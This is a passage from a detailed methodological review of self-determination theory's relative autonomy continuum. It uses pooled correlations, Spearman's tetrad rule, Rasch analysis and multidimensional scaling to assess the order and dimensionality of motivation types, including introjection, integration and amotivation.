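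Howard and colleagues suggested beforehand that external regulation might be closer to intrinsic motivation at work than in sport, because people need to earn a living, while rewards in sport might turn play into work. This was plausible, but the average correlations between the two types of motivation are .02 for work and .06 for sport, which do not support it.

Amotivation's correlations vary even more between domains. Its correlation with external regulation is .72 in physical education, .26 at work and −.08 in education. In work, education and exercise, amotivation correlates slightly more negatively with identified regulation than with intrinsic motivation, even though intrinsic motivation is farther from it on the continuum.

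The correlations differ more between questionnaires than between areas of life. External and identified regulation correlate −.26 on Ryan and Connell's questionnaire in physical education, .19 on the Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale, and .94 on the Academic Motivation Scale. A correlation of .94 would mean that being pushed to study and valuing study are almost the same thing. It also breaks the order, even without integrated regulation, because external regulation correlates only .53 with introjected regulation, its supposed neighbour.

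The .94 is somewhat doubtful because it rests on nine samples whose results vary widely (I² = 99.96%), and a few corrected correlations close to 1 can raise such an average a lot. It also partly explains the high figure for education as a whole. If all the samples have about equal weight, the average correlation between external and identified regulation is roughly .3 in the 23 education samples that did not use the Academic Motivation Scale.

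Averaging can hide differences between questionnaires, as it does for introjected regulation. In the pooled matrix, introjected regulation correlates almost equally with its two neighbours, external regulation (outside pressure) and identified regulation (personal values), at .600 and .603. On the second version of the Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire, it correlates more strongly with identified regulation (.64) than with external regulation (.39). On the sport questionnaire mentioned earlier, the order is reversed, with .23 for identified regulation and .67 for external regulation. Weights based on the pooled distances would therefore suit neither questionnaire.

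Each area of life mostly has its own questionnaires, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the activities and how much from the wording. For example, a difference between exercise and sport may come from the different items used to measure them.

### A stable order, or only an order on average?

Howard and colleagues conclude that the order is stable but the distances vary "slightly". They attribute violations of the order, which they call relatively rare, to this variation and do not regard them as strong evidence against the continuum.

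"Slightly" understates the variation in a correlation that averages −.26 on one questionnaire and .94 on another. If the distances between types vary that much, the order must sometimes fail, because a type that moves far enough will pass its neighbour. One could therefore argue that the order holds mainly in the averages and is absent from many actual groups of people.

A rough calculation suggests how many populations break the order. The order requires external regulation to correlate more strongly with introjected than with identified regulation. Suppose both correlations follow bell curves on Fisher's scale, with the averages and standard deviations that Howard and colleagues report. Then about 29% of populations will fail this requirement if the two correlations vary independently across populations, or about 13% if they are themselves correlated at .8. A few extreme samples, such as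 those behind the .94, may inflate these percentages. But the full order also requires several other comparisons to hold, so "relatively rare" seems to understate how often it fails.

Still, the order reappears when researchers divide the samples, so it isn't only a product of the grand average. The four types from external to intrinsic fall in the expected order in all five areas of life, and on four of the five questionnaires for which Howard and colleagues print separate figures. The exception is the questionnaire with the fewest samples. The order claim holds as a strong tendency with exceptions, and amotivation and integrated regulation follow the order less dependably than the other four types. The spacing claim fails because the distances between types vary even among samples from the same area of life that answered the same questionnaire.

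The number of samples also overstates the variety of the evidence. All 486 used one of 13 questionnaires, and several of these are closely related. Three are versions of the Sport Motivation Scale, three are versions of the exercise questionnaire, and two descend from the same French questionnaire about work. According to Howard and colleagues, the developers of all 13 claim that their subscales follow the simplex order. If developers dropped items that didn't fit, as Ryan and Connell did, some of the agreement comes from how they chose the items. Howard and colleagues had good reason to exclude untested questionnaires, but their result is stronger evidence about how people answer these particular sets of reasons than about reasons that nobody selected with the continuum in mind.

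### Pooled data since 2017

Later authors have mostly treated the 2017 result as a success for the theory. Bureau, Howard and four others (2023) cite a scaling analysis of the same pooled matrix as "robust evidence" that the continuum exists. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed the theory's meta-analyses and also found support for its way of dividing motivation into types. That support is compatible with everything above, because types can be distinct and even ordered without having fixed distances between them.

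Newer methods can better handle the mismatched cells. Hagger and Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, pooled 192 articles about work, with 93,552 participants. They used a technique designed for matrices whose cells come from different numbers of studies, which also allows for several correlations from the same study. They criticise an earlier workplace meta-analysis for filling gaps in its matrix with figures from elsewhere, since this can bias results calculated from it. Hagger and Star wanted to predict outcomes such as job satisfaction and burnout, not to test the continuum. Their models still left substantial differences between studies, even though every study concerned work.

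The data for a more direct test are now public. Howard and Slemp (2026) describe an online database that combines the 2017 correlations with those from later meta-analyses. It holds about 30,000 results from more than 2,000 articles, which users can filter by country, area of life or design and download. Researchers could use the database to count how many samples keep the order from external regulation to intrinsic motivation, and replace the rough estimate of 13% to 29% with an actual figure.

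## Counting dimensions with Rasch analysis and multidimensional scaling

The pooled correlations put the types of motivation in order but don't show whether the types all measure one thing. Researchers have tested this with two methods and reached opposite conclusions. Chemolli and Gagné used Rasch analysis, which checks whether a single quantity can account for people's answers, and judged the evidence for a continuum to be weak. Howard, Gagné and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which places the types as points on a map, and reported that one dimension explains more than 99% of the structure. Both results can be right, because a dimension in Rasch analysis is a quantity that people have more or less of, while a dimension in scaling is a direction on the map.

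### Spearman's rule for a single factor

A simple calculation shows why an order is not the same as a single factor. If a single factor accounts for the correlations among four scores, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. When we split the four scores into two pairs and multiply the two pairs' correlations, we get the product of all four loadings. The three ways of pairing the scores should therefore give the same product. This is the *tetrad rule*, which the psychologist Charles Spearman developed in the early twentieth century while studying general intelligence.

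| Correlations multiplied | Pooled data | Rural children | Physical education |
|---|---|---|---|
| External–introjected × identified–intrinsic | .51 | .25 | .49 |
| External–identified × introjected–intrinsic | .05 | .08 | −.10 |
| External–intrinsic × introjected–identified | −.06 | .01 | −.18 |

In the pooled data, for example, .600 × .854 is .51, but .173 × .313 is only .05. The pooled correlations come from different sets of samples, but the rule also fails in the table's two cleaner cases, the 450 rural children whom Ryan and Connell tested and the 27 physical education samples that used their questionnaire.

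Measurement error can't be the reason, because each product uses each of the four scores exactly once, so error shrinks all three in the same proportion. Scoring external regulation in reverse, so that low external motivation counts as high autonomy, doesn't help either, because it only changes the sign of all three products.

A single factor of relative autonomy cannot explain why introjected regulation correlates about .60 with both of its neighbours. On such a factor, intrinsic motivation would load strongly and positively, external regulation negatively, and introjected regulation near zero. These loadings would account for the slightly negative correlation between external regulation and intrinsic motivation, but they would also make introjected regulation almost unrelated to every other type. The guilt behind introjected regulation must therefore share something with outside pressure,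 and something with personal values, that a single scale of autonomy leaves out.

Factor analyses of individual questionnaires also support more than one factor. Fleming and Scott's five-factor model fitted construction workers' answers better than a one-factor model did, and developers of other motivation questionnaires who tried a one-factor model have rejected it too.

### How the Rasch model works

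The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. The original version applies to items with two possible answers, such as right and wrong. It places people and items on the same line, people by ability and items by difficulty. An item's difficulty is the level of ability at which a person is equally likely to give either answer (Hamel, Sébille and colleagues, 2016).

Motivation questionnaires offer several ordered ratings, so Chemolli and Gagné used an extension called the *partial credit model*. It gives each item a separate threshold for every step up the rating scale:

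log(*P*ₓ / *P*ₓ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ*ₓ

Here *θ* is the person's level, *P*ₓ is the probability that they choose rating *x*, and *δ*ₓ is the item's threshold between ratings *x* − 1 and *x*. The logarithm is natural.

Suppose an item offers the ratings 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, and a worker's level is 0.5. Her level is 1 unit above the lower threshold, so she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose 1 as 0. It is at the upper threshold, so she is equally likely to choose 1 or 2. Her probabilities of choosing 0, 1 and 2 are therefore about 16%, 42% and 42%.

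The formula contains some strong assumptions:

- Each person has one *θ*, which applies to every item, and a higher *θ* makes higher ratings more likely on all of them.
- Once we know a person's *θ*, their answer to one item tells us nothing more about their answer to another. This is called *local independence*.
- All items are equally sensitive to *θ*. In factor analysis this corresponds to equal loadings.

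Chemolli and Gagné quote the psychometrician Isaac Bejar, who pointed out that many psychological processes may affect people's answers to a one-dimensional test, as long as the processes affect every item in the same way. For example, a test of arithmetic word problems requires both reading and calculation, but it can still fit a Rasch model if every problem requires them in the same proportion.

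Researchers check the model by subtracting its predictions from the actual answers. If one dimension is enough, the differences, or *residuals*, should be random noise. To look for groups of items whose residuals rise and fall together, researchers use *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combinations of residuals that capture the most variation. Each combination is a component, and its strength, or *eigenvalue*, is the number of items' worth of variation it captures.

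Deciding how large a residual component must be to count as another dimension takes some judgement. In *Critical Eigenvalue Sizes (Variances) in Standardized Residual Principal Components Analysis (PCA)*, Raîche simulated pure noise and found that the largest eigenvalue was always above 1.40, so a component of that size could be noise. *Dimensionality investigation*, in the documentation for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, treats an eigenvalue of 2.8 as larger than chance would produce. The same guide notes that an arithmetic test can count as one-dimensional for one purpose but as multidimensional for a psychologist diagnosing learning difficulties.

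### Rasch analysis of two motivation questionnaires

Chemolli and Gagné analysed the Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale and the Academic Motivation Scale. Their item statistics cover 16 reasons for putting effort into a job and 24 reasons for studying. These reasons range from external to intrinsic and exclude amotivation.

The individual items fitted well. Chemolli and Gagné used *mean-square* statistics, which compare the size of the residuals with what the model predicts. The ideal value is 1, and they accepted values from 0.5 to 1.5. Every work item fell within that range, and only two academic items, both measuring introjection, were slightly above it. Good item fit is weak evidence for one dimension, because when a questionnaire contains several similarly sized groups of items, the fitted line can fall between the groups without any single item fitting especially badly.

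The respondents fitted the model less well. On the work questionnaire, about 22% answered too erratically for the model, and another 30% answered too predictably, as someone would by giving nearly the same rating to every reason. On the academic questionnaire, about 15% were too erratic and 16% too predictable. Chemolli and Gagné concluded that for more than 1,000 workers and more than 160 students, the estimated level poorly reflected their position on the continuum.

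The residuals also had structure. Chemolli and Gagné found that neither questionnaire was one-dimensional, and Sheldon and colleagues describe the result as two strong components. Chemolli and Gagné argued that researchers should stop combining the subscales into a relative autonomy score and use methods that keep the types separate. Their argument rested partly on this result and partly on statistical problems with the score.

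But it matters what the Rasch line was measuring. Chemolli and Gagné's tables give each item's location, where a higher number means that people were less willing to endorse it. Averaging the items of each type gives:

| Type | Work | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| External | .31 | −.09 |
| Introjected | −.16 | .54 |
| Identified | −.18 | −.59 |
| Intrinsic | −.23 | .05 |

The work items follow the order of autonomy, though three of the types are almost level, and the academic items do not follow it at all. Neither result is much evidence about the continuum, because an item's location measures how popular that reason is, and the theory does not predict that more autonomous reasons are more popular. Ryan and Connell's schoolchildren endorsed identified reasons most and intrinsic reasons least, and this did not affect the order of the correlations.

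On the work questionnaire, external items correlate between .44 and .56 with the overall score, introjected items between .47 and .65, and intrinsic items about .55. Chemolli and Gagné therefore seem to have scored all the reasons in the same direction. If they had reversed the controlled reasons to make a scale of autonomy, introjected items would have correlated weakly with the overall score, since they correlate with reasons from both ends of the continuum. The Rasch line in this analysis is closer to the *amount* of motivation, meaning how strongly people endorse reasons of any kind, than to relative autonomy.

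This changes how to interpret the people who fit the model poorly. A roofer who gives the top rating to every identified and intrinsic reason and the bottom rating to every external and introjected one has a very clear position on the autonomy continuum. But her overall level of motivation is middling, so the model predicts middling ratings throughout. All her answers are far from those predictions, and she would count as erratic. The poor fit shows that an overall amount of motivation describes many people badly, but it is not good evidence against the position claim.

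### The dispute over what Rasch analysis can refute

Sheldon and colleagues replied that the result was inevitable because decades of factor analysis had shown that the items form separate subscales. Two items about guilt will correlate more strongly than a shared level of motivation can explain, because both are about guilt, so they violate the assumption of local independence. Items also differ in their loadings, which violates the assumption of equal sensitivity. In their view, the continuum is an order among the subscales, so a model that assumes there are no subscales cannot test it.

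They added that a simplex naturally produces two components, so the two that Chemolli and Gagné found may even be evidence for the continuum. The pooled correlations among the four types from external to intrinsic bear this out. A principal component analysis of them gives these loadings:

| Type | Component 1 (58% of variance) | Component 2 (33%) |
|---|---|---|
| External | .44 | −.83 |
| Introjected | .81 | −.44 |
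| Identified | .93 | .29 |
| Intrinsic | .77 | .59 |

All the types load positively on component 1, which resembles an overall amount of motivation. The loadings on component 2 rise steadily from external regulation to intrinsic motivation, in the order the theory predicts. A Rasch dimension that measures the amount of motivation would leave relative autonomy in the residuals, where it would look like an extra dimension. Chemolli and Gagné may therefore have interpreted the continuum itself as evidence against a continuum.

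However, finding two components is not enough to establish a simplex, because a bifactor model, with one general factor and a separate factor for each type of motivation, also produces more than one component among the items. The components show that something besides the overall amount of motivation varies, but other evidence is needed to identify it.

Even if the items were bound to break the assumptions of Rasch analysis, that would not save the single-factor claim, because the analysis tests whether items meet those assumptions. According to *More Objections to the Rasch Model*, a defence of the method, the purpose of Rasch analysis is to construct a measure, whether or not the measure describes the data well. If answers don't fit the model, their sum does not measure one quantity. Sheldon and colleagues defend the order by accepting that the types are separate and that further dimensions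 may exist alongside autonomy.

Chemolli and Gagné were right to reject a single factor, and the tetrad rule leads to the same conclusion without the complications of the Rasch model. But they were wrong to treat this as evidence against an order, because types can be perfectly ordered without sharing any factor, as at the invented firm in the first section. Rasch analysis is a reasonable way to test whether the types share a single factor, but not whether they are ordered. Howard and colleagues later wrote that it "may be too conservative and restrictive" for testing the continuum.

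### Drawing a map from correlations

Multidimensional scaling starts with the correlations between types and has three steps.

1. Convert each correlation into a distance, so that strongly correlated types are close together. One way is to subtract the correlation from 1.
2. Place the types as points on a line, on a plane or in a space with more dimensions, so that the distances between the points match the converted correlations as closely as possible.
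3. Measure the remaining mismatch, which is called *stress*, and see how much it falls when the map gets another dimension.

Howard and colleagues applied this to the pooled correlations among all six types. They cite the statistician Joseph Kruskal's rough standards for a common version called stress-I, in which .025 is excellent, .05 is good, .10 is fair and anything above .20 is poor. Their results were:

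| | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized stress | .00246 | .00125 |
| Stress-I | .050 | .035 |
| Dispersion accounted for | 99.75% | 99.88% |

On the line, the types were in the predicted order and fairly evenly spaced, except that identified and integrated regulation were almost in the same place and intrinsic motivation was close to both. Howard and colleagues preferred the line to the plane because it was simpler and fitted nearly as well. Stress was also much lower than in simulated random data.

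The table's three rows are the same result in different forms, so they aren't three separate successes. Normalized stress is the sum of the squared mismatches divided by the sum of the squared distances. Stress-I is the square root of normalized stress, and dispersion accounted for is 1 minus normalized stress. Dispersion accounted for easily exceeds 95%, since even a stress-I of .20, on the border of "poor", gives 96%. The 99.75% is a share of the squared distances between six averages, not of the differences between people, and it doesn't mean that one score captures 99.75% of anyone's motivation.

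Maps with few points are also easy to fit. Six types have only 15 distances between them. The researcher can adjust five gaps to fit them on a line, or nine numbers to fit them on a plane, not counting changes that only move or turn the whole map. Fitting better than random data is also weak evidence for a graded continuum, because two tight clusters, one of controlled types and one of autonomous types, would do so too.

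How well the line fits depends heavily on how correlations are converted into distances. If we use 1 minus the correlation, the distances between neighboring types, going from amotivation through external, introjected and identified regulation to intrinsic motivation, are .49, .40, .40 and .15. They add up to about 1.4, and the direct distance from amotivation to intrinsic motivation is about 1.5, so the points lie almost perfectly on a line. With all six types, the best line has a stress-I of about .05, close to Howard and colleagues' figure.

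Another standard way to convert a correlation *r* to a distance is √(2(1 − *r*)), which is the typical gap between a person's two standardized scores. The same four steps now add up to about 3.3, while the direct distance between the two end types is only 1.7, so the points can't lie on a straight line. The stress-I of the best line rises to about .21, which is poor by Kruskal's standards, even though the correlations have not changed. Howard and colleagues' result shows that the types can be laid out along a line under one sensible definition of distance, but not that motivation has one dimension under every definition.

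Scaling maps how the types relate to each other, so a line supports the order claim, but even a perfect line would not establish the single-factor claim. At the invented firm in the first section, neighbouring types correlated 2/3, types two steps apart 1/3, and the ends 0. Subtracting these correlations from 1 gives distances of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The four types therefore fit on a line with zero stress and 100% of dispersion accounted for, even though no influence is common to all of them.

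The map also doesn't identify what the line measures. Howard and colleagues infer that people experience the types as differing in self-determination, because the types fall along the line in the order the theory lists them. This is plausible, but the calculation uses only correlations, so any other quality that ranks the types in the same order would fit equally well.

### A questionnaire built from all the others

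A theory is unlikely to fail a test with only six points. Sheldon and colleagues set a harder test by mapping individual items. They collected every item they could find from published and unpublished questionnaires about relative autonomy. Two researchers separately judged whether the items in every possible pair expressed the same idea, then wrote a simple paraphrase for each shared idea. Some of the matching items came from different subscales, such as the intrinsic subscale of one questionnaire and the identified subscale of another.

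Sheldon and colleagues kept 35 items for analysis and gave them to 965 students in four samples, two American and two Russian. In each country, one sample explained why they had chosen their major and the other why they went to class. A cluster analysis, which groups items that people answer similarly, found six groups. These matched amotivation and the four usual types, with introjection divided between seeking pride and avoiding shame. The researchers chose four representative items from each group for a 24-item questionnaire.

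Three items did not group as intended. "Want to" and "personally satisfying", both meant as identified reasons, grouped with the intrinsic items. "Money or some other reward", meant as an external reason, grouped with the identified items, and Sheldon and colleagues deleted it on theoretical grounds. Perhaps students who expect their degree to pay well also value it. But rewards are half of the definition of external regulation, and the remaining external items concern trouble, other people's anger or approval, and having no choice. As in Ryan and Connell's work, some of the order in the final questionnaire comes from the choice of items.

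Sheldon and colleagues used non-metric scaling, which tries to match only the ranking of the distances, so the result is the same whether distance is defined as 1 minus the correlation or as the square root of that value. The 24 items did not fit on a line especially well, with a stress of .115, compared with .055 on a plane. On the plane, the items formed a half-circle, running from intrinsic reasons at one end, through introjected ones at the top, to amotivation at the other end.

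They then repeated the analysis with the six subscales. The line and the plane both fitted perfectly, with stress below .001, which illustrates how little a map of six points can test. They also fitted a *circumplex* model, which places the types around a circle and estimates each one's angle:

| Type | Position on a line | Plane, horizontal | Plane, vertical | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | −1.15 | −0.98 | −0.45 | 0° |
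| Identified | −1.15 | −1.09 | −0.12 | 11° |
| Introjected (pride) | −0.41 | −0.51 | 0.54 | 63° |
| Introjected (shame) | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 103° |
| External | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 133° |
| Amotivation | 1.54 | 1.11 | −0.61 | 184° |

The angles follow the predicted order, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. But the gaps between them are uneven, at 11, 52, 40, 30 and 51 degrees. When Sheldon and colleagues required equal gaps, the chi-square measure of mismatch rose from 21 to 185, which is direct evidence against treating the types as equal steps.

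These maps use correlations averaged across the four samples because each sample was too small to map reliably. Averaging hides a sample that breaks the order. Among American students explaining why they went to class, intrinsic motivation correlated .30 with identified regulation, .15 and .11 with the two kinds of introjection, .21 with external regulation and .16 with amotivation. If the order held, the last two correlations would be the lowest, and probably negative. Among American students explaining their choice of major, the same correlations were .77, .21, −.30, −.25 and −.48, very nearly the predicted order. Changing the question affected the structure more than changing the country did, since both Russian samples largely kept the order.

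Sheldon and colleagues also used Ryan and Connell's approach to calculate how closely each sample's correlations matched a simplex. The match ranged from .62 to .84, which corresponds to 38% to 71% of the variance. These percentages come from the simplex calculation, which assumes equal steps between types, but some later accounts quote them as the share of variance that the first dimension of the map explains.

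The journal version, *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum* (2017), kept the 24 items and six subscales and added a question about taking responsibility. The combined sample grew to 1,547 people. The paper's analyses of items and subscales again supported the continuum's order across samples and questions.

### What the second dimension might be

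On the half-circle, the middle types are high on the vertical dimension and the two ends are low. Sheldon and colleagues first described this dimension as distance from the centre of the continuum. Howard and colleagues report that the same group later suggested it represents the effort or self-control each type of motivation requires. Someone who enjoys running needs little self-control to go for a run, and someone with no intention of running exerts none. Someone who runs to avoid feeling guilty has to push themselves.

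The effort reading has some appeal, but the two maps don't agree on where effort would be greatest. Howard and colleagues found external regulation at the top of their vertical dimension. In Sheldon and colleagues' map, the two kinds of introjection are at the top, well above external regulation. Neither map included a measure of effort. Researchers could test the idea by asking people how much self-control an activity takes and checking whether the answers follow the vertical dimension.

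Distance from the centre is the simpler explanation because it needs no second psychological quality. Statisticians call the curve a *horseshoe*, and it often appears when they scale data that have a single order. Correlations cannot go below −1, which limits how different types at opposite ends can look, however many steps lie between them. The ends of the map are then too close together for a straight line, so the line bends. On this reading, the vertical dimension is a by-product of the order, since a type's place along the curve determines its height.

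The choice between these readings matters most for the last step of the continuum. On the horizontal dimension of Sheldon and colleagues' map, identified regulation lies slightly beyond intrinsic motivation, and the item "meaningful" lies further out than "fun", "enjoy" or "interesting". Only the vertical dimension puts intrinsic motivation at the end. If the half-circle is one bent line, intrinsic motivation is still the most autonomous type. If the vertical dimension is effort, people who act from personal values and people who act for enjoyment are about equally autonomous, but differ in how hard they have to push themselves. A tie near the top would be compatible with the theory, since Ryan and Deci already give integrated regulation and intrinsic motivation the same locus of causality. However, the final step of the continuum would then measure something other than autonomy.

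## Disputed places in the order: introjection, integration and amotivation

Introjected regulation, integrated regulation and amotivation are harder to place on the continuum than the other types. Introjection is as close to identified regulation as to external regulation, although researchers usually group it with external regulation. Integration barely differs from identification on most questionnaires, and amotivation may be too different in kind to belong on the continuum.

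### Introjection: pride and shame

Introjected regulation has about the same pooled correlation with external regulation as with identified regulation (about .60), so these correlations give no reason to average it with external regulation as "controlled motivation". Howard and colleagues advise against doing so. They argue that the average mainly reflects what the two types share, and so loses the more positive side of introjection, such as pride.

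External and introjected regulation sometimes have too little in common to average into one controlled score. In *Applying Meaning and Self-Determination Theory* (2024), a pilot study of an online exercise programme, the controlled score had a reliability of only .24 to .49, so the researchers dropped it. But the external and introjected subscales were also unreliable, so combining them may not be the only cause.

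The theory's reason for the grouping is that people can put pressure on themselves, which is easier to accept for shame than for pride. In *Identified Versus Introjected Approach and Introjected Avoidance Motivations*, Assor, Vansteenkiste and Kaplan (2009) examined *introjected avoidance* (acting to escape shame, guilt or low self-worth) separately from *introjected approach* (acting to gain pride or high self-worth).

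Their two studies, of 1,222 children and adolescents in school and sport, found that approach and avoidance introjection were distinct. Avoidance went with worse feelings and performance than approach did. But identified regulation went with much better results than either, and high approach scores did not go with better results, even among young people who also scored high on identification. Shame alone therefore does not explain why introjection compares badly with identification. These results are a good reason to distinguish pride-seeking from identification, but they don't settle how controlled pride-seeking is, because a motive can serve people poorly and still feel like their own choice.

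Sheldon and colleagues report correlations from four student samples that bear more directly on where pride and shame belong in the order. The pride items include "want to feel proud of myself", and the shame items include "would feel guilty if I didn't".

| Pair | US, choice of major | Russia, choice of major | US, going to class | Russia, going to class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride and shame | .24 | .30 | .61 | .56 |
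| Pride and identified | .24 | .31 | .49 | .64 |
| Pride and external | .14 | .21 | .30 | .26 |
| Shame and identified | −.31 | −.12 | .50 | .43 |
| Shame and external | .79 | .62 | .29 | .51 |

Pride is closer to identified than to external regulation in all four samples, and shame is closer to external regulation in three. This agrees with the pooled map, where pride lies between identified regulation and shame.

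When students explain their choice of major, pride and shame hardly correlate, so a single introjection score averages two different motives. Among the American students, that score would correlate .59 with external regulation and −.04 with identified regulation for choice of major, but .33 with external and .55 with identified for going to class. Whether introjection is closer to external or identified regulation would therefore depend on which question the students were answering.

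Sheldon and colleagues also gave the students a questionnaire about how autonomously they act in general. One part measures *self-congruence*, or how well people's actions fit who they are. Another measures *susceptibility to control*, or how easily pressure from others or from themselves moves them. These are the average correlations across the four samples:

| Type | Self-congruence | Susceptibility to control |
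|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .24 | −.07 |
| Identified | .33 | −.09 |
| Introjected (pride) | .22 | .21 |
| Introjected (shame) | .03 | .35 |
| External | −.13 | .35 |
| Amotivation | −.28 | .29 |

Pride correlates about equally with self-congruence and susceptibility to control, whereas identified regulation correlates only with self-congruence, and shame almost only with susceptibility to control. Some of the susceptibility questions are about avoiding shame, which probably inflates the correlation between the two. Pride therefore seems partly autonomous and partly controlled, and it fits neither of the usual two groups well.

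Research on teaching gives another reason to doubt the grouping of introjection with external regulation. Paumier and Chanal (2022), in *The antecedents and consequences of autonomous and controlled motivation*, cite a meta-analysis in which pupils whose teachers gave more support for their autonomy had more intrinsic, identified and introjected motivation, but less external regulation. If introjection were simply a form of control, these pupils should have had less of it too.

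Still, the mixture of pride and shame can't fully explain why introjection lies in the middle. The introjected items on the second exercise questionnaire are about feelings such as guilt and shame, so we would expect introjection to lie near external regulation there, but it lies nearer to identified regulation. The wording of the items may explain this. "I feel guilty when I don't exercise" describes a feeling rather than a reason, and someone who values exercise may feel guilty about missing a session even if avoiding guilt isn't why they exercise.

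Newer questionnaires increasingly separate approach introjection from avoidance introjection. The fourth version of the exercise questionnaire has a subscale for each, with approach items such as "I feel proud of myself when I persist". *Impact of two brief behavioral theory–driven professional training programs* (2026), the plan for a trial in fitness centres, adopts a Portuguese version with 21 of the 28 items because that version fitted best. The 2025 comparison of two sport questionnaires, *Behavioral regulation in sport questionnaire and sport motivation scale-II*, found that introjected items most often had loadings below .5. It attributes this to mixing approach and avoidance items, and recommends splitting them.

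Splitting introjection does not guarantee good measurement. *Who stays?* (2024), a study of music pupils, measured pride with a reliability of .83 but shame with only .52, so nearly half the variation in the shame score was error. Not every analysis finds two kinds of introjection, either. Sheldon and colleagues report that the developers of the Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale wrote both approach and avoidance items, and that their factor analysis kept the two together, as intended.

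### Integration: a missing difference or a missing measure?

Many questionnaires leave out integrated regulation, in which a value also fits with a person's other values and sense of self. The second exercise questionnaire omitted it because it was defined so similarly to intrinsic motivation, according to *Examining the psychometric properties of the Chinese Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire-3* (Luo, Mullin and colleagues, 2022). Sheldon and colleagues did not try to measure integrated regulation, citing a growing consensus that it is very hard to measure and of doubtful validity.

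The pooled correlation of .913 between identified and integrated regulation supports that consensus, since it implies the two types share about 83% of their variance. Howard and colleagues call the types practically indistinguishable and suggest either removing integration from the theory or finding new ways to define and measure it.

The wording of the items may explain why the correlation is so high. The fitness-centre trial lists "I value the benefits of exercise" as an identified item on the fourth exercise questionnaire, while the online exercise study lists "I exercise because I value the benefits it gives me" as an integrated item on the same questionnaire. Respondents are unlikely to tell the two types apart when researchers assign almost the same sentence to both.

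Luo and colleagues used clearer items, such as "I consider exercise part of my identity", and gave the questionnaire to 825 Chinese undergraduates. Their preferred model included a broad factor for autonomous motivation. After they accounted for that factor, most identified, integrated and intrinsic items measured little or nothing specific to their own type. They recommend using a single autonomous score instead of three separate scores.

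This result is not good evidence that integration doesn't exist, because the same reasoning would rule out intrinsic motivation, which collapsed into the same factor. Finding exercise fun is plainly different from thinking it important, and a person can easily do one without the other. The reasons formed one factor because students who reported one kind tended to report the others.

A later study gives a reason not to merge the types. *Associations of autonomous motivation and physical activity with mobile phone addiction* (2026) used the Chinese questionnaire and reported reliabilities of .809 for identified, .819 for integrated and .780 for intrinsic motivation. If all three subscales measured the same thing, combining them should raise the reliability to about .92, because a longer test averages out more error. The combined score's reliability was only .823. By a rough calculation, the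 corrected correlations between the subscales averaged between .4 and .75, well below .913. The exact average depends on how the researchers computed the .823.

Integration also looks more like a separate step on the Behavioral Regulation in Sport Questionnaire. Its correlations with identified regulation and intrinsic motivation are .86 and .84, so if it lies between them, Guttman's product rule predicts that they correlate .86 × .84 = .72. The observed correlation is .71, almost exactly as the theory predicts. But integration's correlations with amotivation, external regulation and introjected regulation are all within .05 of those for identified regulation, so the two differ mainly in that integration is more closely related to intrinsic motivation.

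Other defenders of integration ask whether it predicts anything that identification does not. In a 2006 study, Wilson and colleagues asked 139 Canadian students about their exercise and their reasons for it. *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory* (2012), a systematic review, reports that integrated and identified regulation each predicted exercise when the researchers included all the regulations in the same analysis. When each was considered alone, only integrated regulation, of the two, was significantly related to exercise.

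This evidence is weaker than it appears, because two imperfect measures of the same quality can both be useful predictors in the same regression. Suppose two subscales measure one quality, each with a reliability of .80, and the quality correlates .50 with exercise. Each subscale then gets a standardized regression weight of about .25 when both are included, because each corrects for some of the other's measurement error. With only 139 students, the difference between a significant and a non-significant correlation could also be due to chance.

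*Motivation and eudaimonic well-being in athletes* partly avoids the first problem by using a model that separates measurement error from the underlying types of motivation. Among 399 athletes, identified and integrated regulation each predicted eudaimonic well-being, a sense of living meaningfully and fulfilling one's potential. However, external regulation also predicted higher well-being, which is unexpected under the theory. Heavy overlap between predictors can produce odd estimates like this, so the separate effects of identified and integrated regulation are also uncertain.

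A more basic defence of integration is that rating scales may be the wrong tool for measuring it. Integration is a relation between one value and a person's other values, but the questionnaires cover one activity at a time. A roofer might value both safety and finishing quickly so that her crew gets home. She may sincerely agree that working safely is "consistent with my values", because few people think of something they value as inconsistent with their values. The conflict appears only when the harness slows everyone down. She would therefore give the same rating as a colleague who had worked out how the two values fit together.

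The high correlation shows that current items rarely separate the two types, but the types may still differ. To test this, researchers would need to study people who should show one type without the other, such as workers who value safety but hold other values that conflict with it. They could ask these workers about the conflicts, then see who still follows a safety rule when doing so means giving something up. If a good measure of conflict did not help predict who followed the rule, it would be reasonable to drop integration from the theory. Until then, the evidence supports dropping the subscale more than dropping the concept.

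### Amotivation: the bottom of the scale or off it?

Sheldon and colleagues put amotivation below external regulation because an externally motivated person at least has a stable intention to get the reward. The objection is that autonomy describes how a person relates to their reasons for acting, so someone with no reasons has the least motivation but no position on a scale of autonomy.

The two views predict different correlations. If amotivation is the step below external regulation, it should correlate positively with external regulation, and the correlations should fall towards intrinsic motivation. If it is simply a lack of motivation, it should correlate negatively with every kind of reason. Howard and colleagues' figures for five questionnaires include examples of both patterns:

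| Questionnaire | External | Introjected | Identified | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Regulation in Sport | .83 | .59 | −.14 | −.54 |
| Ryan and Connell's, in physical education | .75 | .02 | −.66 | −.67 |
| Second exercise questionnaire | .53 | −.04 | −.60 | −.49 |
| Multidimensional Work Motivation | .27 | −.17 | −.40 | −.40 |
| Academic Motivation | −.17 | −.14 | −.48 | −.46 |

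The sport questionnaire fits the first view almost perfectly and the academic one fits the second, although each academic figure rests on only three to nine samples. *A motivational approach to perfectionism and striving for excellence* (2022) developed a questionnaire for students in which amotivation correlated about as strongly with external reasons (.205), its supposed neighbour, as with introjected reasons (.209), the next type along.

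Differences in wording may explain some of this. The sport questionnaire includes the amotivation item "I wonder what is the point", which suits an athlete who still turns up but no longer has her own reason to, and who may well feel pressured. The work questionnaire includes "I do little because I don't think this work is worth putting efforts into", which suits someone who has stopped trying and may feel little pressure. Only the first state has an obvious connection with external regulation.

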